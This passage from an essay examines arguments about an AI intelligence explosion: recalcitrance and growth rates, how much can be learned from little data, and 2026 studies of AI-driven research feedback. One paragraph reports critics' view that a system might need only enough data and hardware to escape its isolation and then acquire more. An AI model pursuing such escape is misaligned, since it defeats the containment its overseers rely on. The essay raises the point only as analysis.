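Another reader replied that Benthall needed to show that recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence over the relevant range, but had given little support for this. The table shows a test of that requirement for a system whose optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. In every row, the system's intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 0.693 per year.

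| Effect on recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | Intelligence after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 29% | Infinite after 2.9 years | – |
| Stays the same | 1,024 | About 1 million |
| Rises by 41% | 20 | 63 |
| Doubles | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| Quadruples | 3.9 | 5.4 |

The requirement is stricter than necessary. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, or by 41% each time intelligence doubles, the ten-year result falls from 1,024 to 20. But the reader was right that Benthall doesn't estimate how quickly recalcitrance rises, so his argument doesn't determine which row applies.

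*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a general condition for the first row. If capability I grows at a rate of at least a constant times I^p, with p greater than 1, it becomes infinite within a finite time. If the rate is at most a constant times I, capability never becomes infinite. No real machine can have infinite capability, so an equation that predicts it must stop applying before then.

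Writers also disagree about which rows count as an explosion. Benthall includes exponential growth, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

The rows also depend on how one measures intelligence, which Bostrom's equation does not specify. A system whose test score rises by one point a year is growing linearly if the score itself is the measure, but exponentially if each point is taken to represent a doubling of intelligence.

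Jafari and colleagues propose a capability scale based on prediction. A system gains one unit each time the ratio of its loss to the lowest achievable loss, averaged over a set of tests, falls by a factor of e (about 2.72). A system whose loss is four times the minimum can therefore gain at most ln 4 = 1.39 units. Capability on this scale cannot be infinite if some loss is unavoidable, but closing most of the gap between a system's loss and the minimum within a week could still have enormous practical consequences.

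### How little data could be enough?

Some replies concerned the prior. Benthall treats a good prior as an accident, but a system can learn one from experience with other problems, or find a better one by testing alternatives on data it already has. One reader added that intelligent reasoning consists largely of finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce, which takes more than a fast processor. The search for a seed and the alternating sequence both support this, because a better method or model greatly improved predictions without new observations.

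How much could a system with an excellent prior and unlimited time infer from a small amount of data? In a 2008 short story, Yudkowsky imagined a world of exceptionally intelligent people who receive a coded image from outside their universe every ten years. Within a few images, they work out much of the physics of the outside world. The story is an allegory for a machine that thinks so fast that it has the equivalent of years to study each observation. Yudkowsky also claimed that an ideal reasoner watching ordinary video would soon have general relativity among its candidate theories.

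An ideal agent whose prior covers all computable theories would have general relativity among its candidates before it saw any video, but it would need evidence from the video to rely on the theory. If the video showed two wall clocks, one mounted a metre above the other, general relativity predicts that the higher clock would run faster by about one part in 10^16. At 30 frames per second, this effect would take almost ten million years to move the clocks apart by one frame. An ordinary wall clock can gain or lose half a second a day, an error tens of billions of times larger than the effect.

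Suppose the agent's prior favours Newton's theory by 2^50 to one because it is 50 bits simpler to describe. Both theories give practically the same probabilities for what the video shows, so watching it barely changes those odds. Further thought can't help, because the video contains almost no information about which theory is right. In 2010, physicists detected the effect with two extremely precise clocks about a third of a metre apart. They got the evidence from a better instrument, as the data-processing inequality would lead one to expect.

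The story and the clocks are compatible. An agent can learn a great deal from a few observations if its hypotheses predict visibly different things. If they don't, even an enormous record may not help it choose between them. So a machine that can learn a lot from little data may still be unable to learn a particular fact it needs.

One of Benthall's critics agreed that strictly limiting a system's access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but argued that a system with internet access would have far more data than it could read in any reasonable time. Until it had read the useful part, its progress would depend on how quickly it could read and how much it learned from each page. Self-modification can improve both, but the internet would still lack the results of experiments that nobody has performed.

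Other critics argued that a system might need only enough data and hardware to escape its isolation. It could then acquire more of both, so a limit calculated for the isolated system would no longer apply. Benthall's conclusion about "self-modification alone" therefore covers only part of what worries Bostrom.

### Feedback in AI research in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company progressed from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. These systems work with people, run experiments, and help build successors that train on new data, so they are not isolated. Chen and colleagues found that people keep a supervisory role in nearly all the research they surveyed on self-improving systems. They also cite a finding by Jie Huang and colleagues that language models largely can't correct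 their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse by trying.

Some AI research needs little new data. The result of a training run follows from the code, the training text and the random numbers it uses, so a machine that already has all three can learn the result by doing the calculation. The main constraint on this kind of research is computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, compared with 10% for the final training of its models. Data therefore limits a machine least when it is improving its own intelligence, which is one of the areas where Benthall most needs data to be a limit. But finding out how well a model serves people does require new data.

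Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their main loop has three steps:

- More research effort leads to better algorithms. They estimate that doubling the effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, which means that training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation.
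- Better algorithms produce more capable models. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.
- More capable models increase research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to more than double the effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

To estimate the third step, the researchers use two Claude models, released from February 2025 onwards, whose scores differ by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the models did not raise productivity at the start of that period, the gain is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold increase. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But they also think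 the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current feedback.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If 4.5 points increase research effort by about half, and all the relationships stay constant, algorithms improve a little more than twice as fast as they would with the same outside inputs and no feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this speedup from an explosion using a "reproduction number", which exceeds 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether an explosion has begun or is possible.

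Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no computation, the other would still need as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress of this kind to produce temporary "growth spurts". They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if computing power grows with them. In that case, a company that stopped buying chips would eventually stop improving its models, even if its AI kept inventing better algorithms.

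The researchers think acceleration is more likely in tasks such as software and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers, than across the whole economy. This fits the evidence from fixed data, since computation alone is most useful when the rules are known. But they don't rule out progress spreading from these tasks to others, for instance if an AI discovered algorithms that learn far more from each example. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, say that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

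New data also accounts for some of what people call algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists data that companies get from human experts among the important improvements. It also notes that optimising a program for particular hardware always has a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's stronger claim that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, much of the recent improvement came from the one factor on which Benthall set no limit.

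Acquiring data can become part of the feedback. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more data and computing power to produce still more capable models. In the version of the model that includes this loop, acceleration could sustain itself through data and computing power even if AI contributed nothing to research on algorithms. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how much more capability a company gets from more data. They found hardly any estimates even of what companies spend on data, so the recalcitrance that Benthall listed as unknown in 2015 remains largely unmeasured.
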